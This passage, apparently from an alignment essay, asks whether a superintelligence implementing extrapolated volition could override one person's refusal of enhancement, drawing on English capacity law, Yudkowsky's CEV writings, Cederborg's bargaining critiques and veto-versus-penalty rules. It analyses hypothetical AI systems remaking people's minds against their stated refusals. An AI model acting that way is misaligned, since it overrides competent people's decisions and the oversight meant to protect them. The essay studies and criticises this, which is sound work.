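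### From four days to fifty years

This evidence covers only part of what CEV would do to its model of Ruth. We can learn a little from surveys and explanations about the effect of knowing more, and a little from juries about the effect of thinking longer with other people. No participant became more intelligent than a human can be, so we can't learn from these studies whether extra neurons would change Ruth's answer.

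These deliberations are also very short. Yudkowsky imagines consulting a person after fifty years of growing up, and four days is about 0.02% of that. A trend over four days may not continue, as one British juror illustrates. At the end of the first day, the juror recalled being diagnosed with a genetic condition at 16 and wanting to be rid of it. Now nearly 50, after a happy life that the condition had helped to shape, the juror said "there's no way I'd remove it", but added that the answer might be different a week before the next operation.

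Someone who extrapolated the 16-year-old's preferences by supplying medical facts might have predicted a lasting wish for a cure. After more than thirty years of experience, the same person preferred not to be cured, though even this varied from day to day. The case concerns removing a condition rather than adding an ability, but it shows that people can learn a lot from living their lives that no briefing would tell them.

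Juries are also an imperfect model of growing up together. The British jurors heard a Christian and an Islamic speaker and generally concluded that religious people should not impose their beliefs on others or expect science to comply with them. Some jurors said that minority voices struggled to make themselves understood. Someone who refused enhancement for religious reasons might have been outvoted without hearing any argument she ought to have accepted.

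### One refuser and the average

Even if a much better study showed that information and discussion made a population more favorable to enhancement, it wouldn't show what Ruth would want.

Suppose that of 100 people, 20 support enhancement, 50 are neutral and 30 refuse it. After a year of study, 40 support it, 20 are neutral and 40 refuse. These invented figures roughly follow the pattern in Scheufele's survey. Support could have doubled without any refuser changing her mind, if 20 neutral people became supporters and 10 became refusers. The totals would be the same if 10 refusers and 10 neutral people had become supporters and 20 other neutral people had become refusers.

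To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to follow individuals. If they found that 10 of the 30 refusers came to support enhancement, a system that knew nothing else about Ruth might give her a one-in-three chance of doing the same. But suppose all 10 had refused only because they thought the procedure would destroy their memories. Then none of the refusers who also valued ordinary human limits and didn't want their desires remade would have changed their minds, and the one-in-three estimate would be misleading for someone with those reasons.

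The system can find out how information would affect Ruth by telling her that her memories would survive, giving her as long as she likes to think, and asking her again. This is easier than looking for people more and more like her. For the modest improvements that these studies examine, the system doesn't need to extrapolate from strangers because it can ask the person herself.

People can approve of a technology without approving of its use on people who refuse it. The British jurors who wanted the law changed also joined in recommending a genuine choice, with an option to say no "and be in no way disadvantaged".

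## How does medical law treat refusals that rest on disputed beliefs?

Suppose the system tells Ruth that her memories would survive the upgrade, and she doesn't believe it. Doctors often meet patients who reject what they say, and English judges have had to decide whether such a patient can still refuse treatment. Their rulings are a tested example of a rule that protects refusals even when the person refusing may be wrong about the facts, though they don't settle what a superintelligence ought to do.

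### Good reasons, bad reasons and no reasons

A competent adult in England may refuse medical treatment even if she will die without it. In *Re T* (1992), Lord Donaldson wrote in the Court of Appeal that this right exists whether the patient's reasons are "rational, irrational, unknown or even non-existent". The same court repeated the rule in *Re MB* (1997). A doctor who treats a patient despite such a refusal commits a civil wrong and perhaps a crime.

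The patients in both cases lost, however. Miss T was 34 weeks pregnant when she went into hospital after a car accident. She had never been baptized as a Jehovah's Witness, but she first refused a blood transfusion just after spending time alone with her mother, who was a fervent one. A midwife later gave her a refusal form without explaining that a transfusion might save her life, and she signed it without reading it. According to a teaching case from Hong Kong Polytechnic University, the judges held her refusal invalid because it came from her mother's persuasion. Judges can therefore set aside a refusal because it wasn't the patient's own, but not just because her reasons are poor.

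Miss MB wanted a caesarean section and signed consent forms for it, but she panicked when the needle or the anesthetic mask came near her. A psychiatrist said that at those moments she could think of nothing else. The judges decided that panic had temporarily removed her capacity, and the next morning she consented and cooperated. University Hospital Southampton's *Needle phobia* uses the case to distinguish fear that destroys a patient's capacity from fear that is a competent patient's reason for refusing.

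This distinction helps the version of Ruth who is terrified of surgery and wishes she were braver. If she can think about the operation calmly and still declines because it frightens her, she has capacity. Miss MB had also been asking for her operation between panics, while this Ruth has never asked for one.

The judges in *Re MB* also reviewed an earlier case of a woman in labour who said she would rather die than have another caesarean. Her obstetrician thought she was competent. The judge, who had very little time and only "the scantiest information", concluded that a patient who could say this couldn't be weighing her decision properly. The Court of Appeal later questioned whether he had any evidence for this. If judges could infer incapacity from the refusal itself, the right to refuse for bad reasons wouldn't protect patients.

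### A test that leaves out belief

The Mental Capacity Act 2005 sets out the test of capacity for England and Wales. Cheshire East Council's public guide, *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, lists the Act's principles. Anyone assessing a person must assume that she has capacity unless someone establishes that she lacks it, must take all practicable steps to help her decide, and must not treat her as unable to decide merely because her decision is unwise.

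The Act names four abilities that a person needs in order to make a decision. For Ruth, they would mean roughly this:

| Ability | What Ruth would have to be able to do |
|---|---|
| Understand the relevant information | Follow an explanation of the upgrade, including the likely results of accepting or refusing it |
| Retain it | Remember it for long enough to decide |
| Use or weigh it | Take it into account when deciding |
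| Communicate a decision | Say yes or no by any means |

Under the Act, someone who fails one of these lacks capacity only if the failure results from an impairment of, or a disturbance in, the functioning of her mind or brain.

The list does not include believing the information, although an earlier test did. In *Re C*, where a 68-year-old man with paranoid schizophrenia refused to have his leg amputated, Mr Justice Thorpe divided decision-making into three stages: taking in the information, believing it, and weighing it to reach a choice. After the Act came into force, judges had to decide whether a patient who disbelieves her doctors can still understand and weigh what they tell her.

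### Sudiksha Thirumalesh

The outcome of Sudiksha Thirumalesh's case depended on that question. She was a 19-year-old with a rare and incurable mitochondrial disease. According to the Court of Appeal's judgment in *Thirumalesh Chellamal Hemachandran v Sudiksha Thirumalesh (Deceased)* (2024), she was studying for her A levels when she went into intensive care in Birmingham in August 2022 with pneumonia and Covid. She remained on a ventilator for the rest of her life and had dialysis every other day, but she was fully conscious and could speak through a voice box.

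By March 2023 Sudiksha's doctors were recommending palliative care, which would eventually mean stopping dialysis. She wanted to live long enough to join a trial of an experimental treatment in North America. "I want to die trying to live," she told a psychiatrist. She knew her disease was progressive and might kill her, but didn't believe she had only days or weeks left. She had already proved her doctors' expectations wrong, and she blamed her failing breathing on the after-effects of Covid.

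Two psychiatrists concluded that she had capacity. One had first reported, without meeting her, that she lacked it, but he changed his mind after assessing her. The Official Solicitor, a public official who represented her in court, agreed with them. Only the hospital trust argued that she lacked capacity, saying that her beliefs were delusional.

In August 2023, Mrs Justice Roberts ruled for the trust in the Court of Protection, which decides cases about people who may lack capacity. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *When does disbelieving your doctor shade into incapacity?* quotes her reasoning. She held that a person can understand, use and weigh information only if she believes it is "reliable and true". Because Sudiksha didn't believe her prognosis, the judge found that she couldn't weigh it and so lacked the capacity to decide about her treatment. The judge distinguished this from an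 unwise decision, in which a person grasps the facts and chooses badly. She added that the less certain a fact is, the more careful a court must be before it finds incapacity, but she considered the medical evidence clear.

The judge still had to find an impairment, and Sudiksha had no recognized psychiatric illness and no sign of brain damage. The judge found that a year of painful treatment, with other patients dying around Sudiksha, had probably impaired the functioning of her mind. The Official Solicitor objected that the trust's argument was circular, because it used the same beliefs to show both that Sudiksha couldn't decide and that her mind was impaired. The judge replied that she had relied on wider evidence of trauma.

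Sudiksha died on 12 September 2023, before any court had decided which treatment was in her best interests. Her parents appealed, and in July 2024 the Court of Appeal set the ruling aside. Lady Justice King held, and the other two judges agreed, that the Act does not require a patient to believe her doctors in order to have capacity. Whether she believes them is "relevant, but not determinative". Disbelief may be a sign that she can't understand or weigh the information, but it isn't proof.

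*Re MB* had already taken this position. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Belief and mental capacity*, whose commentator acted for the charity Mind in the appeal, traces the courts' later error to a 2007 judgment. The court in *Re MB* had said only that disbelief may indicate incapacity, but the judge in 2007 cited that passage for the much stronger claim that a person who doesn't believe something doesn't understand it, and later judges followed him.

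The Court of Appeal did not decide whether Sudiksha would have passed the test if Mrs Justice Roberts had applied it correctly. It also found that the judge had erred by not adequately explaining why she rejected the experts' unanimous view. Once her ruling was set aside, the ordinary presumption of capacity applied, so in law Sudiksha had capacity until she died. Lady Justice King added that where a conscious young woman has no identifiable mental illness, "it will take a great deal to displace" that presumption.

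Practical Ethics' *Court rules that patients have a right to disbelieve doctors* (2024) welcomes the result and argues that Sudiksha's beliefs expressed her autonomy because they came from her desire to survive. That argument seems too strong, since a belief that comes from a desire can also frustrate that desire. Someone who wants to live may trust a useless remedy and refuse one that works. The title also slightly overstates the judgment, because disbelief can still count against a patient.

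A case that *Re MB* describes suggests when a court might find that a patient's beliefs make her unable to decide. A woman arrived at a hospital in labour and denied that she was pregnant. The judge decided that she couldn't weigh the information about her treatment, although the psychiatrist had found no mental disorder. She denied something that was happening to her at the time, whereas Sudiksha disputed a forecast of how long she would live. Ruth's belief is more like Sudiksha's, because it concerns what a procedure would do to her in the future.

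In *Re CT* (February 2025), the Court of Protection cited the 2024 ruling when considering whether a person can understand or weigh information she doesn't believe.

### Rosa Pindo Mulla and the fax

Religious refusals of blood usually involve less disagreement about medicine. Rosa Pindo Mulla, a Jehovah's Witness living in Soria, Spain, did not doubt that bleeding could kill her. In 2017 she registered a written refusal of blood "under any circumstances" and said she accepted the risks. She was willing to have any treatment that didn't involve blood.

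According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Pindo Mulla v. Spain* (2024), she began to bleed heavily in June 2018, and her hemoglobin fell from 12.2 to 4.7 grams per deciliter in about two days. She signed another refusal, and the hospital sent her by ambulance to a Madrid hospital known for treating patients without transfusions. While she was on the way, doctors in Madrid faxed a judge to say that a Jehovah's Witness was coming and had verbally refused "all types of treatment". The fax did not name her or mention her written refusals. Within about an hour, the judge authorized whatever treatment was necessary to save her.

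She arrived conscious and was recorded as fully alert. Nobody told her about the judge's decision or went through the usual consent procedure with her, and she still thought she was there for treatment without blood. Surgeons performed a hysterectomy and gave her three transfusions, and she found out the next day.

In September 2024, the court's Grand Chamber held unanimously that Spain had violated her right to respect for private life. It confirmed that a competent adult may refuse treatment even when refusing could be fatal, but added that this right isn't absolute. In an emergency, the refusal must be clear, specific and current. If doctors still have real doubt about what a patient wants after reasonable efforts to find out, they should save the patient's life.

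The judges faulted the Spanish authorities' decision-making process because the duty judge had lacked essential information and nobody had properly considered whether the patient could still decide for herself. They didn't say what the duty judge should have decided with the full facts. According to Mental Capacity Law and Policy's commentary, two of the judges who agreed with the result regretted that the court hadn't affirmed self-determination more clearly.

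One of Spain's arguments was close to an appeal to extrapolated preferences. The government said that some patients at the Madrid hospital changed their minds about refusing treatment once they realized they might die, so nobody could assume that Pindo Mulla would have stuck to her decision. She replied that she would not have wavered. The court answered that a competent patient is free to change her decision "as much as to maintain it". The doctors could have tried asking her whether she still refused treatment.

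Extrapolation could go much further than Spain did. A system that had concluded there is no divine command about blood might predict that a fully informed Pindo Mulla would accept a transfusion. The European judges examined whether the refusal was really hers and whether she was still capable of making that decision, but they didn't ask whether her religion was true.

Ruth's attachment to ordinary human limits resembles Pindo Mulla's refusal because it doesn't depend on a disputed fact about the procedure. Her objection to having her desires remade may not depend on one either. If the system also predicts that the upgrade would change what she wants, she has correctly understood one of its consequences.

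### When Ruth hears the evidence and still doubts it

Only Ruth's belief about her memories might raise a question about her capacity. Under the Act, the system would first have to take all practicable steps to help her decide. It could explain the evidence in terms she finds clear, introduce her to people who kept their memories after the upgrade, and let her consult an expert independent of the system. The system would have to offer her the information, though she could choose not to accept it.

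An assessor could then ask her to describe the evidence and say what she would do if it were correct. If she can do both and still thinks the system is mistaken, there is little reason to doubt her capacity. If she can't consider that the evidence might be correct, there is more reason to doubt it, but to conclude that she lacks capacity, the assessor would still have to find that something had impaired her mind.

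Sudiksha's case shows that this second requirement may be weaker than it looks, because Mrs Justice Roberts found an impairment that no psychiatrist had diagnosed. A system could likewise find an impairment in Ruth by attributing her disbelief to fear of change and then citing the disbelief as proof of the fear. The Official Solicitor's objection would apply to that reasoning too. Some countries omit the requirement, as Ireland did in its 2015 capacity law.

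The system also couldn't call Ruth incapable on the grounds that a more intelligent version of her would weigh the evidence better. Lord Donaldson wrote in *Re T* that capacity is not a question of how intelligent or educated a person is. If being less intelligent than another mind made a person incapable, everyone would lose the right to refuse as soon as a much more intelligent machine existed.

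If Ruth has capacity, her answer decides the matter. In *Re B* (2002), the court held that doctors may not override a competent patient's decision by appealing to her best interests, and that a hospital had committed a trespass by treating a severely disabled woman against her wishes. The paralyzed Mr. R. had full capacity, so English doctors could not lawfully have kept him on his ventilator for the sake of his earlier values, as the intern wanted.

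What a patient would have wanted matters mainly when she can't decide. If she is unconscious and has left no instructions, doctors treat her in her best interests, which they judge partly by what she would probably have chosen. If she did leave a clear refusal that covers the situation, Lord Donaldson held that speculation about what she would have chosen can't justify ignoring it. The Court of Appeal returned to decisions for people without capacity in *Townsend v Epsom & Helier*, a ruling that Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Is there space for clinical decision-making in relation to incapacitated adults?* (2026) describes as very significant for such patients, but Ruth has capacity.

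CEV reverses this order by starting from the extrapolated preference and counting even a competent person's present decision as only one input.

### Lower stakes, better predictions

The legal comparison might seem to support Ruth's refusal even more strongly than the patients' refusals. She is healthy, and the decision is not urgent. In *Pindo Mulla*, the patient's right to refuse had to coexist with the state's duty to protect her life, but declining a better memory endangers nobody. If a patient may refuse blood even when she could die without it, it is hard to see why Ruth may not refuse an enhancement.

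Lord Donaldson also held that a more serious decision requires greater capacity. In hospital, refusing treatment is often the more serious choice because it can't be undone once the patient dies. For Ruth, accepting is more serious, since she can refuse the upgrade now and still accept it next year, but may be unable to reverse it once she has it. His principle would therefore support checking her capacity more carefully if she accepted than if she refused.

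This advantage would shrink if the enhancement also stopped aging, because it could then give Ruth centuries of life, and refusing it might eventually kill her. Her position would then be much like that of a patient who refuses blood, but without the emergency. The English rule would still protect her, because it covers refusals that lead to death.

The comparison is weaker on certainty, because a superintelligence might be wrong far less often than doctors are. Doctors make mistakes, so a patient who disbelieves them is sometimes right. Sudiksha had already outlived her doctors' expectations, though they were probably right about her prognosis in the end. Suppose doctors are right in 95% of factual disputes with patients, and the system in 99.9%. If disbelief proved incapacity, 50 of every 1,000 people who disbelieved doctors would lose the right to decide despite being correct, compared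 with one of every 1,000 who disbelieved the system.

But the Court of Appeal did not rely on doubts about the doctors. It described the evidence that Sudiksha was dying as overwhelming, and said that disbelief would not be decisive even against an objectively verifiable medical consensus. The European judges likewise declined to question the Madrid doctors' view that Pindo Mulla's life was in danger. So the rule doesn't depend on the doctors being wrong, although judges may find it easier to accept because doctors are fallible. The English rule also protects the refusals of the other 999 people in the invented example, who are wrong about the facts.

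Ruth may also have more reason for doubt than a patient does. A patient can ask for a second opinion from a doctor with similar training, but Ruth may find nobody who can check a superintelligence's work. Until she has good evidence that it is accurate and honest with her, disbelieving it is a sensible precaution rather than a sign that she can't weigh information.

The legal process also divides the work among different people. In Sudiksha's case, the hospital made the prognosis, psychiatrists assessed her capacity, the Official Solicitor spoke for her, and a judge decided. When that judge made a mistake, three other judges corrected it, though too late for Sudiksha. A superintelligence that predicted what Ruth would want, judged whether she was competent to refuse, and then carried out the upgrade would do all of these jobs itself. It could be accurate about her memories but wrong about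 her capacity, and Ruth would have nowhere to appeal.

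## Can one person refuse if humanity's extrapolated will favors enhancement?

An English court would ask whether Ruth is able to decide and, if she is, leave the decision to her. CEV instead acts on what extrapolated humanity agrees on, so whether Ruth stays as she is depends partly on the wishes of billions of other people and on how the system combines them.

### Ten percent against sixty

In Yudkowsky's account of coherence, a wish counts for more when people hold it with stronger emotion or a "more settled philosophy", so the majority does not always prevail. He writes that a strong, unmuddled preference of 10% of humanity might outweigh a minor, muddled preference of 60%.

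He gives no formula, but an invented one shows how this could work. Multiply the number of people on each side by the strength of their wish (0 to 10) and by its clarity (0 to 1). Because blocking agreement should be easier than creating it, the system acts only if support is more than twice the opposition. In a world of 100 people, where anyone not listed is indifferent, three cases might look like this:

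| Case | Support for enhancing everyone | Opposition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild majority, firm minority | 60 × 2 × 0.5 = 60 | 10 × 9 × 1 = 90 | Blocked |
| Firm majority, firm minority | 85 × 6 × 0.9 = 459 | 10 × 9 × 1 = 90 | Goes ahead |
| Mild majority, one refuser | 99 × 2 × 0.5 = 99 | 1 × 10 × 1 = 10 | Goes ahead |

In the last case, Ruth refuses as firmly as anyone can and still loses to people who only weakly support enhancement. In a population of 8 billion with the same strengths of preference, blocking that majority would take about 380 million people like her. If the supporters were as firm as those in the second case, blocking them would take about 1.7 billion.

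Whether Ruth can refuse therefore depends largely on how strongly other people want her enhanced. According to Arbital, a small group of animal-rights activists could probably protect animals under CEV, because most people would gain little from hurting them. Similarly, people who love their own enhancements may not care whether a stranger is enhanced. They would care more if they thought unenhanced people were suffering or holding everyone else back.

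Arbital describes it as fair that the activists should have to use some of their negotiating strength on animals. If the same applies to refusers, they will have less influence on other questions even if they are protected, because they will have used some of it to keep the minds they already had.

Comparing the strength of different people's wishes is also difficult. In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025), Thomas Cederborg examines a method that rescales everyone's preferences to have the same variance and then adds them up. His example is Bob, who wants one particular future and considers all others equally worthless. If there are a million possible futures, rescaling puts Bob's favorite about 1,000 units above the rest. For someone who likes half the futures and dislikes the others, the gap is only 2 units, so Bob outvotes about 500 such people. With enough possible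 futures, he outvotes everyone. The method gives this advantage to people who are hard to please, however firmly others hold their wishes. Ruth would not get it, because she could be content in any of the countless futures in which she keeps her present mind.

### Which Ruth gets counted?

The table assumes that people who refuse enhancement now would still refuse it after extrapolation. But the system predicts that Ruth's idealized self would accept the upgrade, so she could count as a supporter instead of an opponent. Her present refusal would still carry some weight, though perhaps not much.

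Ruth's best hope may be people who want the upgrade for themselves but object to forcing it on anyone. Suppose 30 of the 100 people hold this principle clearly and with a strength of 8, while the other 70 are as firm as the majority in the second case. Support is then 378 and opposition 240, so the system doesn't act. Ruth could keep her mind as it is even if nobody else wanted to live as she does, provided enough people, perhaps including an enhanced Ruth, believed in her right to refuse.

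### "Not over me, but over themselves"

A reader named Christian Rovner was uncomfortable with leaving such a right to other people's opinions, and Yudkowsky included their exchange in the 2004 paper. One passage that worried Rovner describes a case in which 80% of humanity turns out to be selfish even after extrapolation. The majority might then vote to disenfranchise the other 20%, or to make sure that the minority grew up selfish too. Yudkowsky calls this "a real possibility". Making the minority selfish would change their desires against their will. Ruth fears the same thing, though her would-be benefactors have kinder motives.

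Yudkowsky replies that an AI can learn about an inalienable right only from the people who believe in it. He asks whether Rovner would want a small minority's belief in such a right to have power over him if he didn't share it. Rovner answers, "Not over me, but over themselves."

Ruth could say the same, since she isn't asking to stop anyone else from upgrading. Yudkowsky objects that this would build individual control into the structure of the system. When Rovner says that libertarianism means not imposing your will on others, Yudkowsky tells him to go one step further and not impose libertarianism on humankind.

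The two impositions in this reply are not equally serious. Letting Ruth refuse takes away other people's power to change her mind but leaves their own minds alone, while letting the majority decide could make her lose the desires she most wants to keep. Yudkowsky admits that if libertarianism is correct, he is wrong to design a starting procedure that allows coercion. But he isn't sure that it is correct, and he thinks moral caution favors beginning with everyone.

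### Why begin with everyone?

His main argument is that humanity could undo a mistaken decision to start collectively, but not a mistaken decision to start by treating everyone separately. After a collective start, extrapolated humanity can later vote to give each person control over her own future. After an individual start, nobody has the power to rewrite the rules that divide people up and govern how they interact, so the programmers would have to get those rules right on their first try. Yudkowsky calls the move from collective to individual control a "one-way hatch" and says he would start with individuals if the hatch opened the other way.

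The rules would also have to specify who counts as an individual. A collective could decide later whether to include chimpanzees, but a system of separate individuals needs that decision before it starts.

Infants are a harder case. A six-month-old has no wish to become an adult, and the expectation that she will comes from her parents and her genes. Yudkowsky worries that a machine that considered only the infant's own psychology might produce a kind of super-infant instead of a human adult. Somebody has to choose a default for infants, and also for people with brain damage or Alzheimer's disease, who might likewise not want what others would consider a rescue.

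This is a good reason not to leave infants to their own extrapolated wishes, but it has little bearing on Ruth, who can state what she wants. A system could use collective defaults for people who can't decide and leave everyone else alone, much as English law distinguishes between patients who have the capacity to decide and those who don't.

The hatch argument is that starting with a collective decision keeps humanity's options open. But the collective could use its power to take away Ruth's options. If it enhanced her before adopting individual rights, those rights might come too late, because she might be unable to recover her old desires or might no longer want them.

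Yudkowsky expects the successor to his starting procedure to include a bill of rights, perhaps one that binds humanity forever. He predicts that people will say afterward that those rights should never have been subject to a vote. But he doesn't trust himself to write the list, because he thinks that if he listed ten rights, he would get at least three wrong.

That argument is stronger against a long list than a short one. If each of ten rights independently has a 70% chance of being correct, the chance that all of them are correct is about 3% (0.7¹⁰). A list with only the right to refuse changes to one's own mind would have a 70% chance. A 30% risk of a permanent mistake is still large, but a collective procedure that might remake people against their will carries risks too.

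### Growing up to a minimum

In his discussion of infants, Yudkowsky also speculates that humankind might require every mind to grow to a minimum standard. For a child, such a requirement would postpone a choice until she can make it.

If the standard were above the level of an ordinary adult, Ruth would be treated like the child and would have to take the upgrade before deciding whether to keep it. Yudkowsky leaves open whether an older and wiser mind could choose to become a six-year-old's mind again. Even if it could, the enhanced Ruth would be the one deciding whether to return, and her desires might be different by then.

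Whether Ruth meets the standard depends on what it measures. If it measures the ability to understand and weigh a decision, she already meets it. But suppose it requires at least 80% of average intelligence. When everyone scores 100, the minimum is 80 and Ruth passes. If half the population then upgrades to 200, the average rises to 150 and the minimum to 120. Ruth, still at 100, now fails because other people upgraded.

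### The fanatics' bargain

Arbital suggests that a parliament could help CEV deal with disagreement. Each person has a delegate, and the delegates negotiate as if one randomly chosen vote would decide the outcome, although the system doesn't actually draw one. This is meant to make majorities bargain with small groups, because an ignored group's delegates can vote for whatever they like best, and everyone has to negotiate as if that vote might win.

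In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023), Cederborg shows that this arrangement gives the most power to people who most want to hurt others. He imagines a few fanatics who believe that everyone else is a heretic and deserves the worst punishment a superintelligence can devise. The fanatics' delegates will vote for this punishment unless the heretics' delegates agree to a lesser one. The heretics' delegates must treat the worst punishment as a real possibility, so they agree. The lesser punishment can still be horrific, such as creating a quadrillion minds for each heretic to care about and then tormenting those minds, as long as the superintelligence can devise something far worse.

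Yudkowsky accepted the criticism in his 2023 addition to Arbital's page and gave a simple numerical version of it. Suppose 1% of people want to create Hell for everyone else, and that Heaven is worth 1, getting nothing is worth 0, and Hell is worth −100. A 99% chance of Heaven and a 1% chance of Hell is then worth −0.01 (0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100). The other 99% would be better off getting nothing, so the 1% can take the entire future in return for not creating Hell. Yudkowsky agreed that this is more than enough reason to abandon the random vote as a starting point. He added that anyone who can't reliably spot the problem, possibly including himself, isn't smart enough to implement CEV.

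The same bargain could override Ruth's refusal even if her delegate represented her perfectly. Suppose 1% of people want to punish anyone who stays unenhanced. If she rates the punishment at −2,000, an unwanted upgrade at −10 and being left alone at 0, a 1% chance of punishment is worth −20 to her, so her delegate would accept the upgrade to avoid it.

Cederborg argues that the obvious fixes fail. One fix would let delegates vote only for options that make nobody worse off, but no such option exists among billions of people with conflicting wishes. For example, somebody will object even to leaving Ruth without the upgrade she doesn't want.

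Another fix is to drop the random vote, but doing so removes the minority's leverage along with the fanatics'. If 51% of people agree about everything, they win every vote and can harm the other 49% even if they only slightly prefer to. In ordinary politics, such a weak preference would rarely be worth the risk of a civil war, but a superintelligence could act on it at no risk to the majority. Yudkowsky's rule that the strength of people's preferences counts as well as the number of people who hold them might prevent this, if the rule were still in force when the system started.

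### Dave cracks his knuckles

Cederborg thinks these failures have a common cause, and illustrates it with Dave, whose situation is close to Ruth's. Dave cracks his knuckles and wants to remain the type of person who likes doing so. Everyone else wants him to stop being that type of person, and an AI could change him without side effects. Nobody in the example, including Dave, has any view about individual autonomy.

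An AI that does what the group wants will change Dave. Cederborg concludes that no AI that simply carries out a group's will, including any version of CEV, can give each person meaningful influence over which preferences about her the AI adopts. He considers such influence necessary but not sufficient for safety.

Real people care about autonomy, so a real group might well leave Dave alone. But his safety would then depend on their principles, just as Ruth's would depend on the 30 people who opposed forcing the upgrade on anyone. If those people changed their minds, neither Dave nor Ruth could do anything about it.

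### Wishes that mean well

Cederborg's 2023 proposal is to modify the parliament so that it takes a preference about a person, whom he calls Steve, into account only if at least one of two conditions holds:

1. The preference counts as concern for Steve's well-being.
2. Steve would approve of the AI taking it into account.

The same rule applies to everyone. It limits which wishes count in the decision, whereas a veto would limit which actions can result from it. The fanatics' wish to punish Steve meets neither condition, so the fanatics lose their bargaining power.

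The first condition is a problem for Ruth. A neighbor who wants her enhanced because he thinks slow thinkers hold back the economy isn't concerned for her well-being, so his wish counts only if she approves. But her sister may want her enhanced so that Ruth can understand more, live longer and avoid regret, and that wish counts whether or not Ruth approves. If billions of people share the sister's wish, the modified parliament could still vote to override Ruth's refusal.

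Other safeguards against malice also wouldn't block kind wishes to improve Ruth. If selfish people dominate CEV, Arbital suggests a fallback that removes any part of the extrapolation that would disregard other people's welfare if it had unchecked power. Ruth's sister would pass that test. Yudkowsky also expects love to add up across humanity while hatreds cancel out, because groups that hate each other want opposite things. If so, the fanatics would be less of a threat, but the kind wishes to improve Ruth would add up too.

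Dropping the first condition would protect her better, since nobody's wishes about her would count without her approval. But infants can't approve of anything, so the system would have to ignore their parents' concern for them. A possible compromise is to apply the first condition only to people who can't decide for themselves.

Even then, the second condition is ambiguous, because it asks what Steve *would* approve. If the system asks an idealized Ruth, she might approve of her sister's wish on behalf of the actual Ruth, who rejects it. The condition protects Ruth's refusal only if the system asks Ruth as she is now.

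### A separate world for Ruth

Some proposals avoid combining everyone's wishes by giving people separate futures. Yampolskiy (2019) suggested personal universes. *The ELYSIUM Proposal* (Roko, 2024) would give each person an AI "Advocate" that builds a utopia to suit them. People could also pool their resources and live together. A few baseline rules would apply everywhere, such as bans on unwanted torture and on using one utopia as a weapon against another.

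Ruth could then live among others who value ordinary human limits, while her enhanced neighbors went elsewhere. Roko argues that most human conflict comes from proximity, so separation would remove much of the need for policing. He also suggests a "cosmic block" that would keep other utopias from knowing a person exists, except through a few agreed tests, such as whether torture is taking place.

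In the discussion of the essay, Cederborg objects that some Advocates would serve people who want to hurt or change others, and would be much cleverer than the people who wrote the baseline rules. In his example, an Advocate trying to punish Steve can't torture him, so it creates a possible later version of Steve who consents to existing and then suffers entirely because of how his own mind works. The rules don't forbid this, and Steve would be horrified by it.

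Roko's suggestion for settling disputes between utopias creates a more direct danger for Ruth. Anyone could stop a computation in someone else's utopia by giving up as many resources as it uses, and both sides' resources would then be destroyed. Cederborg replies that ten people with modest needs could use this to kill nine others with almost no loss to themselves. If everyone has 100 units and the ten need only 10 each, they have 900 to spare, which is enough to shut down nine worlds. Shutting down Ruth's world alone would take only 10 units from each of them, so they could threaten to do it unless she took the upgrade.

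Roko answers that the system must prevent people from making threats they don't intend to carry out. Cederborg argues that these people would be willing to carry out their threats, so a ban on bluffing wouldn't stop them. Roko concedes that he has no fully satisfactory answer to people who want a say in one another's utopias.

Even with a perfect barrier between worlds, Ruth would still have her own Advocate, which acts on her extrapolated volition (the "EL" in ELYSIUM stands for "Extrapolated voLitions"). If it predicts that her idealized self would accept the upgrade, it may decide that the best utopia for Ruth is one in which she has it. Nobody else's wishes would be involved, and the people who might have objected on her behalf would be in their own worlds.

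## Should a present refusal be a veto?

If Ruth's present refusal were a veto, it would block the upgrade whatever her extrapolated preferences were, and even her own Advocate could not override it. How well the veto protected her would depend on how the designers wrote it, and the easiest way to weaken it would be to make it one goal among others.

### Punishing an innocent man

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagines a mob rampaging through a town because of a crime. Punishing an innocent man would calm the mob. Someone who wanted as few rights violations as possible would punish him, since the mob would otherwise violate many more people's rights. Nozick instead thinks rights are side constraints, which limit what each of us may do even when violating one would stop other people from doing worse.

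A machine that protects refusals could face the same choice. Suppose a clinic director is about to upgrade ten unwilling patients, and the surest way to stop him is to rewrite his desires against his will. A machine that minimizes the number of refused changes would do it, because that would mean one refused change instead of ten. If the machine were instead under a side constraint against making refused changes itself, it would have to do something else, such as lock the clinic.

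Nozick's best-known reason for side constraints only partly helps Ruth. He argues that people are separate, so a gain to one person doesn't make up for a sacrifice imposed on another. But an override would be for Ruth's own benefit, and Nozick accepts that a person may make a sacrifice now for a later gain, as when someone goes to the dentist, although that person chooses to go. He also argues that people can form an overall idea of how they want to live and act on it, which fits Ruth's case better. He leaves open whether the constraints still hold when breaking one would avert a catastrophe.

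### A limit or a price

Let V(a) be how well an action *a* satisfies extrapolated preferences, and let R(a) be the number of refused changes to people's bodies or minds that the system makes by taking that action. Designers could write either of these rules:

- **Veto:** maximize V(a) subject to R(a) = 0. The system does whatever best satisfies extrapolated preferences, but considers only actions that change nobody who has refused.
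- **Penalty:** maximize V(a) − λR(a). The system may change people who have refused, but loses λ points for each one.

Suppose λ is 100 and leaving Ruth alone scores 0. The predicted benefits here are invented:

| Predicted benefit of upgrading Ruth | Score after the penalty | Penalty rule | Veto rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | −60 | Leaves her alone | Leaves her alone |
| 95 | −5 | Leaves her alone | Leaves her alone |
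| 150 | 50 | Upgrades her | Leaves her alone |
| 1,000,000 | 999,900 | Upgrades her | Leaves her alone |

Raising the penalty only raises the threshold. Even with a penalty of 5 million points, the system would upgrade Ruth if she would then make discoveries worth 0.001 points to each of 8 billion people, because that adds 8 million points.

A powerful system would also be good at finding upgrades that only appear to clear the threshold. Suppose it considers 1,000 upgrades for Ruth. None is worth more than 100 points, but each has an independent 1% chance of appearing to be. The chance that at least one appears to be is over 99.99% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰), and a system following the penalty rule will then choose one that does.

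The veto wastes an enormous benefit in the last row of the table, as someone who trusts the predictions could object, and anyone who supports a veto has to accept that loss. Designers could let the veto lapse above some very high threshold, as Nozick's remark about catastrophe might suggest, but a large enough prediction would then override it too.

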